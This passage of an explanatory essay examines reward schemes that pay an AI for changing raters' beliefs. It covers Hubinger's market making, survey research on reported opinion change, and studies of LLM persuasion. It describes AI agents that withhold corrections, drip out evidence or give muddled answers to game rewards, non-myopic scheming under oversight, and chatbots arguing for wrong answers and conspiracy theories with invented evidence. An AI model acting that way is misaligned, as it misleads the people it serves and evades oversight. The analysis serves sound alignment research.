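claim alone: 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31

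claim and correction: 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The proper calculation supports the paper's point more strongly, because the seller earns seven times as much, rather than twice as much, by withholding the correction.

The buyer would be better off without this seller. Given everything the seller knows, the event has a probability of 0.2, so the buyer's expected score is 0.05 nats lower if she states 0.4 than if she had stayed at 0.1. Yet she credits the seller's message with a gain of 0.31.

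Rewarding each step would have brought out the correction. If the reward is the unsigned change in belief, the claim earns 0.3 and the correction another 0.2, so a seller who has made the claim still gains by correcting it. This is Grace's argument again. A developer who rewards every step gets the correction but also creates an incentive to mislead first and correct later, while one who rewards only the overall change loses the correction.

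A suspicious buyer could correct for the seller's silence if she knew that the seller had checked the second fact. If that fact had come out the other way, the seller would have gladly mentioned it, because it would have raised her credence to 0.5. She could therefore take silence as bad news and move to 0.2 anyway. But she would have to know that there was a second fact to ask about, and people often consult an AI because they don't know which considerations are relevant.

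### Forecasting where the rater will end up

Like Grace's scheme, Hubinger's market making proposal rewards each step. Grace's informant earns money by changing what the buyer thinks now, while Hubinger's AI earns a reward by changing a forecast of what the rater will think at the end of the conversation.

The method trains two models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

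1. The predictor states a probability for the rater's final answer being yes.
2. The adversary sees this forecast and writes a message intended to change it as much as possible.
3. The predictor reads the message and makes a new forecast. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops changing.
4. The rater reads all the messages and gives a final probability.

The predictor receives a logarithmic penalty for each forecast, based on how far it was from the rater's final view. The adversary's reward for a message is the absolute change in the forecast. After training, the developers discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

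The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader who can influence the event can expect to profit by moving its probability away from the price in either direction. If the price is p and the trader changes the probability to q, each dollar spent on "yes" shares brings an expected profit of (q − p)/p when q is higher than p, and each dollar spent on "no" shares brings (p − q)/(1 − p) when q is lower. If the price is stable despite this incentive, it must already allow for everything such traders could do. In the analogy, the event is the rater's final opinion and the traders' influence is arguments, so a stable forecast is an estimate of what the rater would think after hearing every argument that might change her mind.

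This deals with the missing correction. A predictor that has seen many such exchanges learns that claims of this kind are usually corrected, so when the adversary makes the claim, it forecasts the rater's final belief of about 0.2 rather than 0.4. The adversary gets a reward of 0.1 for the claim instead of 0.3. If the predictor mistakenly forecasts 0.4, the adversary's best next move may well be to make the correction.

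Hubinger hopes to deter outright lies in a similar way. Each message comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, and the next adversary can question that copy or inspect its internal workings. Exposing a lie should return the forecast to where it was before the lie, which earns the next adversary a large reward. Over time the predictor should learn to disregard lies, so lying would earn no reward.

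The reward for each message is still the unsigned change in belief, though, so an adversary that looks ahead can still earn more reward by releasing its evidence slowly. Hubinger therefore requires the adversary to be myopic, meaning that it chooses each message only for the reward it earns at that step. A myopic adversary does best by giving all the evidence for one side in a single message, and at the next step it can do the same for the other side.

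Hubinger considers this requirement "more of a feature than a bug". Other proposals for training advanced AI safely also need some form of myopia, usually over a whole training episode. The developer then has to work out whether a model that plans several steps ahead is also planning beyond the end of the episode. With myopia at each step, any planning ahead is a warning sign, which ought to be easier to spot. Hubinger would use the predictor to help human overseers look for such planning. The overseers would also have to check the predictor itself, because developers will deploy it and a predictor can influence the outcomes it forecasts.

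*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models that trade on a shared probability. It allows for agents that can't see past information, which it presents as a way to prevent long-term scheming. This would stop plans that rely on remembering earlier moves, but an agent needs no memory to follow a rule of releasing one small hint at each step. Hiding the past is therefore a weaker safeguard than making the agent indifferent to future rewards.

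### Does the forecast settle on the truth?

Readers raised several objections in replies to Hubinger's post. The most detailed probably came from Rohin Shah, since the replies include a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, which *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* credits to Shah and others.

This commenter first argued that the method wastes the rater's effort. Suppose a rater has to judge the sum of 1,000 numbers but can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, where two AIs defend opposing answers, the debaters can split the list in half, find the half they disagree about and split that again. After about ten rounds they reach an addition that the rater can check. In market making, the rater has to reach the right answer herself from the arguments she sees. She has no reason to trust the adversary's subtotals, so she needs on the order of 1,000 messages.

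Hubinger's answer was to let the adversary cite the predictor. The adversary could write that the predictor gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second, so the total must be x + y. The rater checks only the final addition. If the predictor is right about short lists, an adversary can earn reward from any mistake the predictor makes about a list twice as long, so training should correct that mistake too. The same reasoning extends to longer lists, up to 1,000 items. Hubinger develops the theory in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*.

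The commenter replied that this requires the rater to trust answers she can't verify, and that citations can be circular. An adversary might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger agreed that every question has to break down into smaller ones, and thought a rater could ensure this in theory for anything computable. The smaller questions are obvious for lists of numbers, but hard to identify for a question like whether a merger will raise prices.

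The second objection is more damaging because it concerns the incentives themselves. Suppose someone has flipped many coins and the question is how many landed heads. The two models can see every coin, but the rater can look at only one per message, and there are far more coins than messages. The rater counts the heads she has seen and assumes half of the rest are heads.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins are heads, and the adversary can send ten messages. The rater starts at 500. If the adversary shows her one random coin per message, she sees six heads on average and ends at 6 + 495 = 501, far from 600. The predictor does best by forecasting 501 at the start, because its target is her final answer, not the real count. Each head then moves the forecast up by 0.4 and each tail moves it down by 0.6, so the average size of the change is 0.48. The adversary earns about that much with every message.

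In the outcome Hubinger wants, by contrast, the predictor states the correct count immediately and no message can move it, so the adversary earns nothing. The adversary does better by being unpredictable, because the predictor can't allow in advance for coins that the adversary chooses at random. The commenter suspected that the same thing might happen even with few enough coins to show them all, because the adversary could sometimes say nothing to keep the predictor guessing.

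Hubinger replied that this strategy isn't myopic in the intended sense, because an adversary that randomizes to keep the predictor uncertain is choosing messages for their effect on how the predictor has learned to forecast. A myopic adversary would treat the predictor as fixed and pick the message that moves it most. The commenter answered that once the predictor has adapted to random messages, sending them earns more at every step, and asked how anyone would train an adversary not to exploit this. Hubinger suggested starting with a training method that credits each message only with its own immediate reward. This would remove incentives against myopia without guaranteeing it, so developers would also need oversight and tools for inspecting the model's reasoning. Hubinger conceded that whether these would work was "still pretty unknown".

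The commenter's position seems stronger. Once the predictor ignores all messages and gives the right answer, every message gets the adversary zero reward, so training no longer favors the messages that led there. If the adversary drifts into showing random coins, the rater's final answers become harder to predict, the predictor has to use the messages again, and showing random coins starts to be rewarded. The reward doesn't push the two models back toward the right answer. The commenter guessed that training wouldn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data, and proposed writing a small program to test this.

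A third objection, which the commenter credits to a reader called Ofer, is that a forecast can settle without being right. The adversary's first message might shift the rater's belief as far as possible and persuade her to read nothing else. Later messages then have no effect, so the forecast is stable from the second step onwards. Debate has the same weakness, as noted in the replies. In the post itself, Hubinger acknowledges the milder problem that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

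People can't settle some questions in any reasonable time. Another commenter asked what the predictor would do with a question as hard for us as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" would have been for an educated person in 1690. If training always stops after a fixed number of messages, the forecast will reflect whatever the rater thinks at that point. Hubinger would train until the forecast converges, but said that what the predictor would do with a question that takes much longer to settle depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet.

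### Judging every message at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present their own reward as a generalization of market making to tasks other than yes-or-no forecasts. It doesn't need a predictor. Several copies of the same AI, all with the same knowledge, take turns to add a message or pass. After each message, the evaluator notes what she would choose if she had to decide now. When no copy wants to add anything, she looks back over the whole exchange and values each message in the light of everything she has read:

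reward for message n = E[value of her choice after n − value of her choice before n, given all the messages] − price of n

In the missing-correction example, her choice is the probability she states. Suppose the first copy makes the claim alone, moving her from 0.1 to 0.4, and the second adds the correction, moving her to 0.2. She can then see that 0.4 was a worse estimate than 0.1. If the messages are free, the claim earns −0.05 nats and the correction earns +0.09. The first copy would have earned more, +0.04, by giving both facts together, which would have left the second with nothing to add. Withholding the correction therefore loses 0.05 nats here, whereas it earned a seller 0.31 before.

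If the evaluator's score is a squared error and her final credence is r, a free message that moves her from p to q earns (p − r)² − (q − r)². This is the expected accuracy gain for a single message, with her final credence in place of the credence that the evidence warrants. The rewards for a whole conversation add up to the squared difference between her first and last credences, however many messages the copies use, so splitting can't raise the total.

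That total is also why the number of copies has to be open-ended. A fixed group could collude to leave the evaluator as far as possible from where she started and share a large reward. If another copy can always join, it can earn a reward by undoing their work.

According to the paper, when every copy plays its best strategy, the first copy gives an answer that no later copy can profit from adding to, given the replies that the addition would provoke, so all the others pass. Among such answers, the first copy picks the one that the evaluator values most on reading it. The AI therefore still tries to impress the evaluator, but only with messages that would hold up if another copy challenged them.

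This assumes, as the paper's model does, that the evaluator draws the right conclusions from each message and from the fact that a particular AI chose to send it. If the last message misleads her with rhetoric, her final credence is wrong. She uses that credence to score every earlier message, so an honest one can lose its reward.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a choice between two options to show that the reward has a flaw even with an ideal evaluator. On the evaluator's initial information, the first option looks better by one unit. A low-cost piece of evidence shows that the second is better. Another low-cost piece appears to refute it, and a third would refute that refutation but costs 100 units. The second option is better given all the facts. If a copy gives the first piece of evidence, another can refute it at low cost, and no copy will spend 100 units to defend a gain of one.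 The first copy would end up with −1, so it says nothing, and the evaluator keeps the worse option.

Here she loses only one unit, far less than the defense would cost. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from a suppressed truth never exceeds the cost of defending it, but they have no proof yet. Even if they find one, the guarantee would be weakest for claims that take a long argument to establish but only one plausible sentence to cast doubt on.

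## Asking raters whether they changed their minds

All the formulas so far take p and q, the rater's credences before and after reading, as given. In practice a developer has to get them from people, and there are several ways to ask. From cheapest to most expensive:

- **An "I updated" button.** The rater clicks it after reading, as on Metaculus or on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a "delta" to comments that changed their view.
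- **A change question.** The rater chooses between "more", "less" and "no change" when asked how the answer affected her confidence in the claim.
- **A counterfactual question.** The rater gives her credence after reading, then imagines what it would have been if she had never seen the answer.
- **Credences before and after.** The rater sets the slider twice, with the answer in between.
- **A control group.** Other raters, chosen at random, set the slider without seeing the answer.

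The first two give a reported change, and the fourth gives a measured change. The counterfactual question combines the two, since it gives two numbers but one of them is a guess.

A developer would like to rely only on a button that raters press to report whether an answer changed their minds. That would be enough if people could tell how an answer had affected their beliefs. Political pollsters have assumed for decades that people can do this.

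### People answer a different question

In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely." Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. This is response substitution, in which people use a question about how their opinion changed to report what their opinion is.

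Graham and Coppock tested this by giving Americans political information that few of them would have known. One random group got the change question straight away, and another got it after stating their opinion on a scale. A third took part in an ordinary experiment, in which half read the information, half didn't, and everyone gave an opinion. The difference between the two halves' average opinions gives the information's average effect. Afterwards, those who had read the information answered again while imagining they didn't know it, and those who hadn't were shown it and answered again. These second answers supplied the counterfactual estimates.

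One item was about Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. The percentages below come from *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, which fixes two swapped column headings in a table.

| Effect of the accusation on support for Cornish | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question: "less likely" to support him | 86.8% | 24.3% |
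| Change question after stating an opinion: "less likely" | 63.0% | 38.3% |
| Counterfactual question (points on a 7-point scale) | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Experiment (points on the same scale) | +0.02 | −2.01 |

In the experiment, the accusation hurt Cornish among Republicans and did little harm among Democrats, but answers to the change question suggest the opposite. Only a quarter of Republicans reported withdrawing support. Democrats had hardly any support to withdraw, so they used the question to say what they thought of him.

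Asking people for their opinion first let them express it without using the question about change. Across nine pieces of information, this lowered the share who reported any change by about 10 percentage points. The drop was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, though the last two figures have wide margins of error. On some items the difference was much larger. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 tax cuts, 70.3% of a group of 37 Republicans said it made them more supportive, compared with 29.8% of a group of 47 who had stated their opinion first. In the experiment, the list had no clear effect on support for the tax cuts in either party.

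Ten of the items came with an experiment, and counting Democrats and Republicans separately gives 20 comparisons. Answers to the change question implied the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of them, and answers to the counterfactual question did so in 3. Random guessing would be wrong in about 10, so the change question was no better than chance.

The contrast between 12 and 3 probably makes the counterfactual question look slightly better than it is. Its estimates reuse the opinions people gave in the experiment, so a chance difference between the two halves pushes both results in the same direction, while the change question went to separate people. Some of the true effects were also close to zero, where getting the direction right is mostly luck. In two of the counterfactual question's three errors, neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The third error was for Cornish among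 Democrats. The size could be wrong even when the direction was right, and the counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experiment in 6 of the 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the counterfactual question as a measure of what people believe about their own change of mind.

These were partisan topics, and a rater may well answer a change question honestly when she has no stake in the topic, such as the age of a bridge. The small drop among independents suggests this. But raters of AI answers also want to express whether they liked the answer. If the only button on the screen is marked "I updated", a pleased rater will be tempted to press it, and the developer will again be rewarding approval. The order effect suggests a simple precaution, which is to ask for the rater's credence and her opinion of the answer before asking whether she updated.

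### A verdict in the middle of a survey

Researchers have since tested the counterfactual question more rigorously. Before that, *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) used it to study Donald Trump's indictment over classified documents. Republicans who got the change question said that the indictment made them support Trump more, while answers to the counterfactual question suggested that it slightly lowered Republicans' support. The counterfactual result was more believable, but there was no experiment to compare it with.

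Trump's conviction in New York on May 30, 2024 provided something close to one. YouGov was re-interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans every four weeks, and the verdict arrived partway through a round. About 38% of that round had already answered and 62% answered afterwards, so researchers could compare the two groups. Among people who had backed Trump in the previous round, the three methods gave three different results:

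- On the change question, 60.5% said that the conviction made them much more likely to vote for Trump.
- On a counterfactual pair of questions, asked before the verdict, about 10% said they would vote for Trump if the jury acquitted but not if it convicted.
- Actual support was 1.5 points higher among those who answered after the verdict than among those who answered before, a difference well within the margin of error.

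The direction of the milder answers to the change question did not help predict whether supporters stayed with Trump. He kept 90% of those who said the verdict made them "somewhat more likely" to vote for him and 92% of those who said "somewhat less likely."

Among the people whose support supposedly depended on an acquittal, only about 66% still backed Trump shortly before the verdict, compared with 94% of his other supporters. The conviction didn't widen this gap. They were lukewarm supporters who would have stopped backing him at the same rate whatever the jury decided. Like the Democrats who disapproved of Cornish, they were asked about a change in their opinion but reported how strong it was.

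These voters had a harder task than an AI rater would, because they had to forecast their reaction to an event weeks ahead, while a rater who has just read an answer only has to remember what she thought five minutes ago. Even so, if she can set the slider before reading, she shouldn't have to rely on memory.

The wording of a yes-or-no question matters too. In a YouGov (2024) poll, 7% of registered voters said Trump's conviction had led them to rethink their vote. In a New York Times and Siena College poll that June, 29% said the conviction had made them more or less likely to support him. The samples differed, but the difference in questions explains most of the fourfold gap. Raters would probably click "I updated", "this changed my mind" and "this made me think" at equally different rates, so a developer can't compare rewards from before and after changing the label.

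### Ranking answers and ranking people

Research on health campaigns offers a reasonable argument for asking people anyway. Campaign designers often test messages by asking viewers how persuasive they are. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes across 40 cases, and concluded that the ratings are valuable for planning campaigns. The argument is that if the people who call a message persuasive tend to be the ones it persuaded, the ratings should be able to identify the best message.

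Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, showed that this doesn't follow. In an invented example, twelve people each see one of three messages. Each person rates how persuasive the message is, and a separate measure records how much it persuaded them.

| Message | Each person's rating and measured persuasion | Average rating | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
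| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve people, the two scores have a correlation of 0.96, yet the ratings put the messages in exactly the wrong order. Nearly all of the correlation comes from differences between people, which are 30 points or more. The messages differ by only a few points, so their reversed order barely lowers the correlation.

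Training an AI depends on the small differences between answers, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores. If an easily impressed rater adds ten points to every score, the gaps stay the same, so knowing which raters are open to persuasion contributes nothing to the reward. A developer who generated these three messages and kept the best-rated one would keep A, the least persuasive.

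Ratings have also been poor predictors of how well real messages persuade. O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The message with the higher average rating was more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

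O'Keefe suspects that the ratings mostly measure how ready people already are to change. Smokers who have set a date to quit find anti-smoking adverts convincing, while committed smokers find them stupid. When the first group later quits more often, the ratings seem to have predicted the adverts' effect, even if the adverts had none. An experiment on US government adverts against vaping fits this explanation. People who said the adverts affected them had weaker intentions to vape than people who said they were unaffected. But average intentions were practically the same in the group that saw the adverts (1.59) and the control group (1.58), so the adverts hadn't changed them.

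*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with material that a language model had helped to write. Participants read an essay, talked with a chatbot or played a text-based game, each covering the same five arguments about recycling or public transport. Those who played the game reported learning less than those who read the essay, but did better on a quiz 24 hours later. A developer who used reported learning as a reward signal would have favored the essay over the game.

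O'Keefe's review drew three published replies. Joseph Cappella defended perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the success of actual campaigns supports using it to plan them. O'Keefe later answered that such defenses mistakenly rely on correlations between people, and admitted making the same mistake in the review. Reliability doesn't solve this problem, because ratings can agree with each other perfectly and still rank the messages wrongly.

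The reply from Seth Noar and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They pointed out that the studies varied widely in design and in how they measured perceived effectiveness, and called for more research. Asking whether an advert is convincing is different from asking whether it makes the rater want to quit, and a review that pools the two could hide a good question among bad ones. In the vaping experiment, only the second kind of question predicted people's beliefs and intentions once the researchers took both into account, but this is again a correlation between people. Another reason to ask raters about themselves comes from *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, in which 195 people judged messages about cancer screening. They gave higher ratings the closer the question came to asking about the effect on people in general.

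Questionnaires can still show reliably which message works better if they ask for people's opinions on the topic rather than their opinions of the message, which are a poor guide. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior.

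Measuring belief change is also difficult because messages don't differ much in how persuasive they are. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or give plain facts, and found a typical correlation of about 0.10 between the choice and persuasiveness. If scores follow a bell curve, comparing one reader's score for each message would identify the more persuasive of two such messages only about 56% of the time.

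That is no better than the 58% for perceived persuasiveness, but the errors are different. Measurement errors are mostly random, so they shrink as readers are added. The figure rises to about 71% with 16 readers per message and 92% with 100. A reward model trained on many noisy comparisons benefits in the same way. The 58%, however, already comes from averages over many people, so adding more won't improve it.

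### What goes wrong with two sliders

Recording a rater's credence on a slider before and after reading avoids response substitution, because she never has to say whether she changed her mind. It also avoids relying on her memory of her earlier opinion. According to research that Graham and Coppock cite, people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who has moved from 50% to 70% may sincerely recall starting at 65%, and so not press the "I updated" button. People can also believe they changed when they didn't, particularly if the change would be flattering.

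Recording the first answer can affect the second, however. The rater may start from her first number and not adjust far enough (anchoring), or she may not want to look inconsistent. The preprint of *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) mentions this wish for consistency as one way the counterfactual question could go wrong. In its survey on Trump's first impeachment, 72.1% of people gave identical answers to the actual question and the counterfactual one. They may all have been right that the news made no difference to them, but we can't tell from the two answers alone.

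Anchoring that cuts every change in half does little damage, because the answers stay in the same order. The developer can check for anchoring by skipping the first question for a random share of raters. If those raters end up at the same average credence as everyone else, asking in advance did no harm.

A wish to please the experimenter is a more serious problem, because it doesn't affect all answers equally. A rater who sees the same slider twice will guess that she is expected to move it, and she can infer the direction from the answer. That direction is obvious when an essay argues hard for one side and unclear when the essay is balanced, so the bias rewards one-sidedness. Giving a control group text on an unrelated subject won't reveal this, because that text doesn't suggest a direction. A better control is a bare assertion without evidence, such as "The bridge opened before 1900". Some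 of the resulting movement may reflect reasonable trust in the AI rather than politeness, but an answer with real arguments should produce much more movement.

Lastly, people don't set sliders precisely. Suppose that a rater's credence is 0.5, and each time she reports it she makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. She reads a message with nothing in it and her credence stays the same. The difference between her two reports still has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, and its average size is

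expected unsigned change = √(2/π) × 0.14 ≈ 0.11

The empty message therefore earns 0.11 under unsigned change. The plain ironwork report, which moves a rater from 0.5 to 0.6, would earn 0.1 if raters made no errors. With their errors it earns about 0.14, only 0.03 more than the empty message, even though it contains real evidence.

Squared change copes better with noise of this sort. The errors add 0.02 on average to every answer's reward, which leaves the gaps between answers unchanged. But that is only true if every answer leaves the rater equally able to state her credence. Suppose that another message contains no evidence and is so muddled that her second report has an error of 0.2:

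| What the rater reads | Unsigned change | Squared change | Accuracy gain (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty message | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Plain ironwork report | 0.14 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Muddled message without evidence | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The muddled message now scores higher on both rewards that ignore direction. An AI could learn in training to give confusing answers without intending to confuse anyone, because those answers would score well. Accuracy gain penalizes the muddled message, but computing it requires knowing the right answer. Directional change gives the message an average reward of zero, since the errors are as likely to go down as up.

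A developer without an answer key can remove the noise by having two raters with similar starting credences read the same answer, then multiplying their changes together instead of squaring one rater's change. Independent errors average out in the product, so the empty and muddled messages both get zero and the ironwork report gets the correct reward, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A single product is still very noisy, so this works only as an average over many pairs. It also doesn't remove errors that raters share, such as those caused by a wish to please.

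### A recommended procedure and its cost

These problems suggest a procedure for paid raters:

1. Turn the question into a claim with a right answer, and ask each rater for a credence from 0 to 100 before she reads anything. Skip this step for a random fifth of raters.
2. Assign each rater at random to one of the AI's answers, to a text on an unrelated subject or to a bare assertion. Tell raters that their pay doesn't depend on whether they change their minds.
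3. Hide the first credence and ask for a second in the same words, before any other question.
4. Ask what she thought of the answer, and only then whether it changed her mind.
5. Average the measured changes for each answer, and rank the answers by those averages. For a reward that ignores direction, average the products of pairs of raters instead.

The control groups matter more for checking the ranking of answers than for producing it. If everyone's credence rises by three points when they are asked a second time, subtracting that drift lowers every answer's average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer who uses directional change and compares only answers to the same question could therefore leave the controls out most of the time. They are needed to compare rewards across questions, or to find out whether the answers changed raters' beliefs at all.

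The main difficulty is that each answer needs its own raters, because a rater can be persuaded from scratch only once. She can compare four answers side by side and say which she likes best, but after reading the first she no longer has the credence she started with.

Suppose a developer has four answers and wants to detect a difference of five percentage points between two of them. If reporting errors of 0.1 are the only noise, 16 raters per answer who give both credences will put the two in the right order 84% of the time. Because a fifth of raters skip the first question, the developer needs 20 per answer, plus 20 for each of the two control texts, which makes 120 readings. At five minutes each, one question takes ten hours of rater time, whereas one person could read the four answers and rank them by preference in about twenty minutes. Raters also differ in how strongly they react to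 the same answer, so the real number would be higher. Asking them again some weeks later whether the change lasted would take more time still.

Few developers would pay thirty times as much for every training example. But they could run the full procedure on a few hundred questions, which would take a few thousand hours, and use the results to test the "I updated" button from step 4. The test has to follow O'Keefe's rule and compare answers, not raters, by checking whether the answers that get the most clicks also have the largest measured changes. If they do, the developer has some basis for using clicks on the remaining questions. The developer would have to repeat the check as training changes the AI's answers.

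## What changes minds, and whether it brings them nearer the truth

A developer could use clicks that pass this check to learn which answers change minds, but not whether they change them for the better. The biggest natural collection of such clicks is the record of deltas on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to challenge it.

### What wins a delta

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied 3,051 of these discussions, containing about 293,000 comments. They had a language model describe each reply's aim in a word or two, grouped the roughly 1,700 resulting phrases into ten strategies, and had a model relabel the replies with those ten. They then used logistic regression, a standard way of relating features to a yes-or-no outcome, to see which strategies were associated with a delta.

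| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility, including by citing evidence | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

Positive numbers mean that a strategy was associated with more deltas. The regression also lets each strategy's effect vary with a language model's forecast of the outcome, so the numbers are better for ranking the strategies than for measuring the size of their effects.

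*Change My View*, a companion paper by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, gives an example. Someone argued that a well-paid job they disliked would be better than an enjoyable job with low pay. One commenter opened by explaining what was wrong with this reasoning and received no delta. Another, whose thread earned a delta, began "Beyond a point you are right", agreed that more money helps people who have little, and then argued that it matters less once they are comfortable.

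Freeborn and colleagues suggest that concessions make readers more receptive to evidence. Suppose some evidence makes a claim 90% likely if the speaker is reliable and leaves it at 50% if not. A reader who gives the speaker an 80% chance of being reliable ends at 82%, and one who gives only a 30% chance ends at 62%. A speaker who concedes a point may seem fairer to the second reader and so raise that reader's estimate closer to 82%. But this moves the reader toward the speaker's view, which is an improvement only if the speaker is right.

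The evidence for this explanation is thin. The companion paper acknowledges that politeness, reply length or choice of topic might explain the pattern. It also acknowledges that the label for logic and evidence may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. Commenters may also concede more once the poster has started to soften, when a delta is already likely.

More importantly for a designer, nobody has a list of correct answers for these discussions. Many of the views are about what someone ought to do or prefer, and even on factual questions a delta shows only that the poster's view changed. Like a click on the Metaculus button, it could mean a complete reversal or a small qualification, and posters have no symbol for becoming surer of their original view. If conceding is the best way to win a delta, a model trained to win them could also end up behaving fairly similarly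 to the flatterer that belief-change rewards were meant to exclude.

In an experiment that began in November 2024, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments on the forum without telling its users. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that 17% of AI comments based on the post alone won a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. The rate was only 9% for a model trained on past delta-winning comments, although the two conditions used different mixtures of models. It was 18% for comments tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The team says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the posters never consented to the experiment or the AI profiling, which was a serious ethical failure.

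### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Testing whether persuasion makes people more accurate requires questions with known answers and persuaders who argue for both right and wrong ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did this with an online quiz. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 answered ten two-option questions, such as trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either one of the other 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, while human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion.

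| Persuader | Accuracy working alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up study) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude was better than people at helping and also better at misleading. Averaging its two columns gives 68.8%, so an AI that argued for a random side would leave quiz takers 1.5 points less accurate than if they had worked alone. With DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, the loss would be 4.6 points. (The follow-up used a partly different set of questions.)

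These averages may understate how well truthful persuasion works compared with deception. Since 70% of answers were already right, a truthful persuader could raise accuracy by at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to 70. Claude's truthful arguments corrected 41% of the wrong answers and its deceptive ones spoiled only 22% of the right ones, which looks like an advantage of about two to one for truth.

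However, the same ratio could arise even if arguments for true answers were no more persuasive than arguments for false ones. If 40% of a group know the answer to a question with two options and the other 60% guess, the group will also score 70%. Everyone who gets it wrong is guessing and should be easy to persuade, but most of those who get it right know the answer. So even if Claude were equally good at pushing guessers in either direction, it would change a much larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The quiz is therefore good evidence that people who know the answer are harder to mislead, but weak evidence that true answers are easier to argue for.

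Quiz takers became more wary of the AI. The share who went along with Claude's arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when the answer was wrong, but did not clearly fall when it was right. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time overall, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This wariness is healthy, but it complicates a reward scheme, because the same answer would get a lower reward from an experienced rater than from a new one.

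### Into and out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than most quiz questions because people have more invested in them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that conversations with a chatbot can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. That study tested only whether a chatbot could reduce belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could reduce or increase belief in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

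In one study, 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. After a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, participants rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so lower belief almost always meant greater accuracy.

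In three of the four experiments, the chatbots also had permission to invent evidence. The table shows the average change for the models that mostly followed their instructions.

| Model | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
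| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The simple averages of the two columns are 17.2 and 17.1 points, so arguments for the truth had essentially no advantage. The 95% confidence intervals for the two GPT-4o experiments also allow only a small advantage, at most about 1 point in one experiment and 3.6 points in the other.

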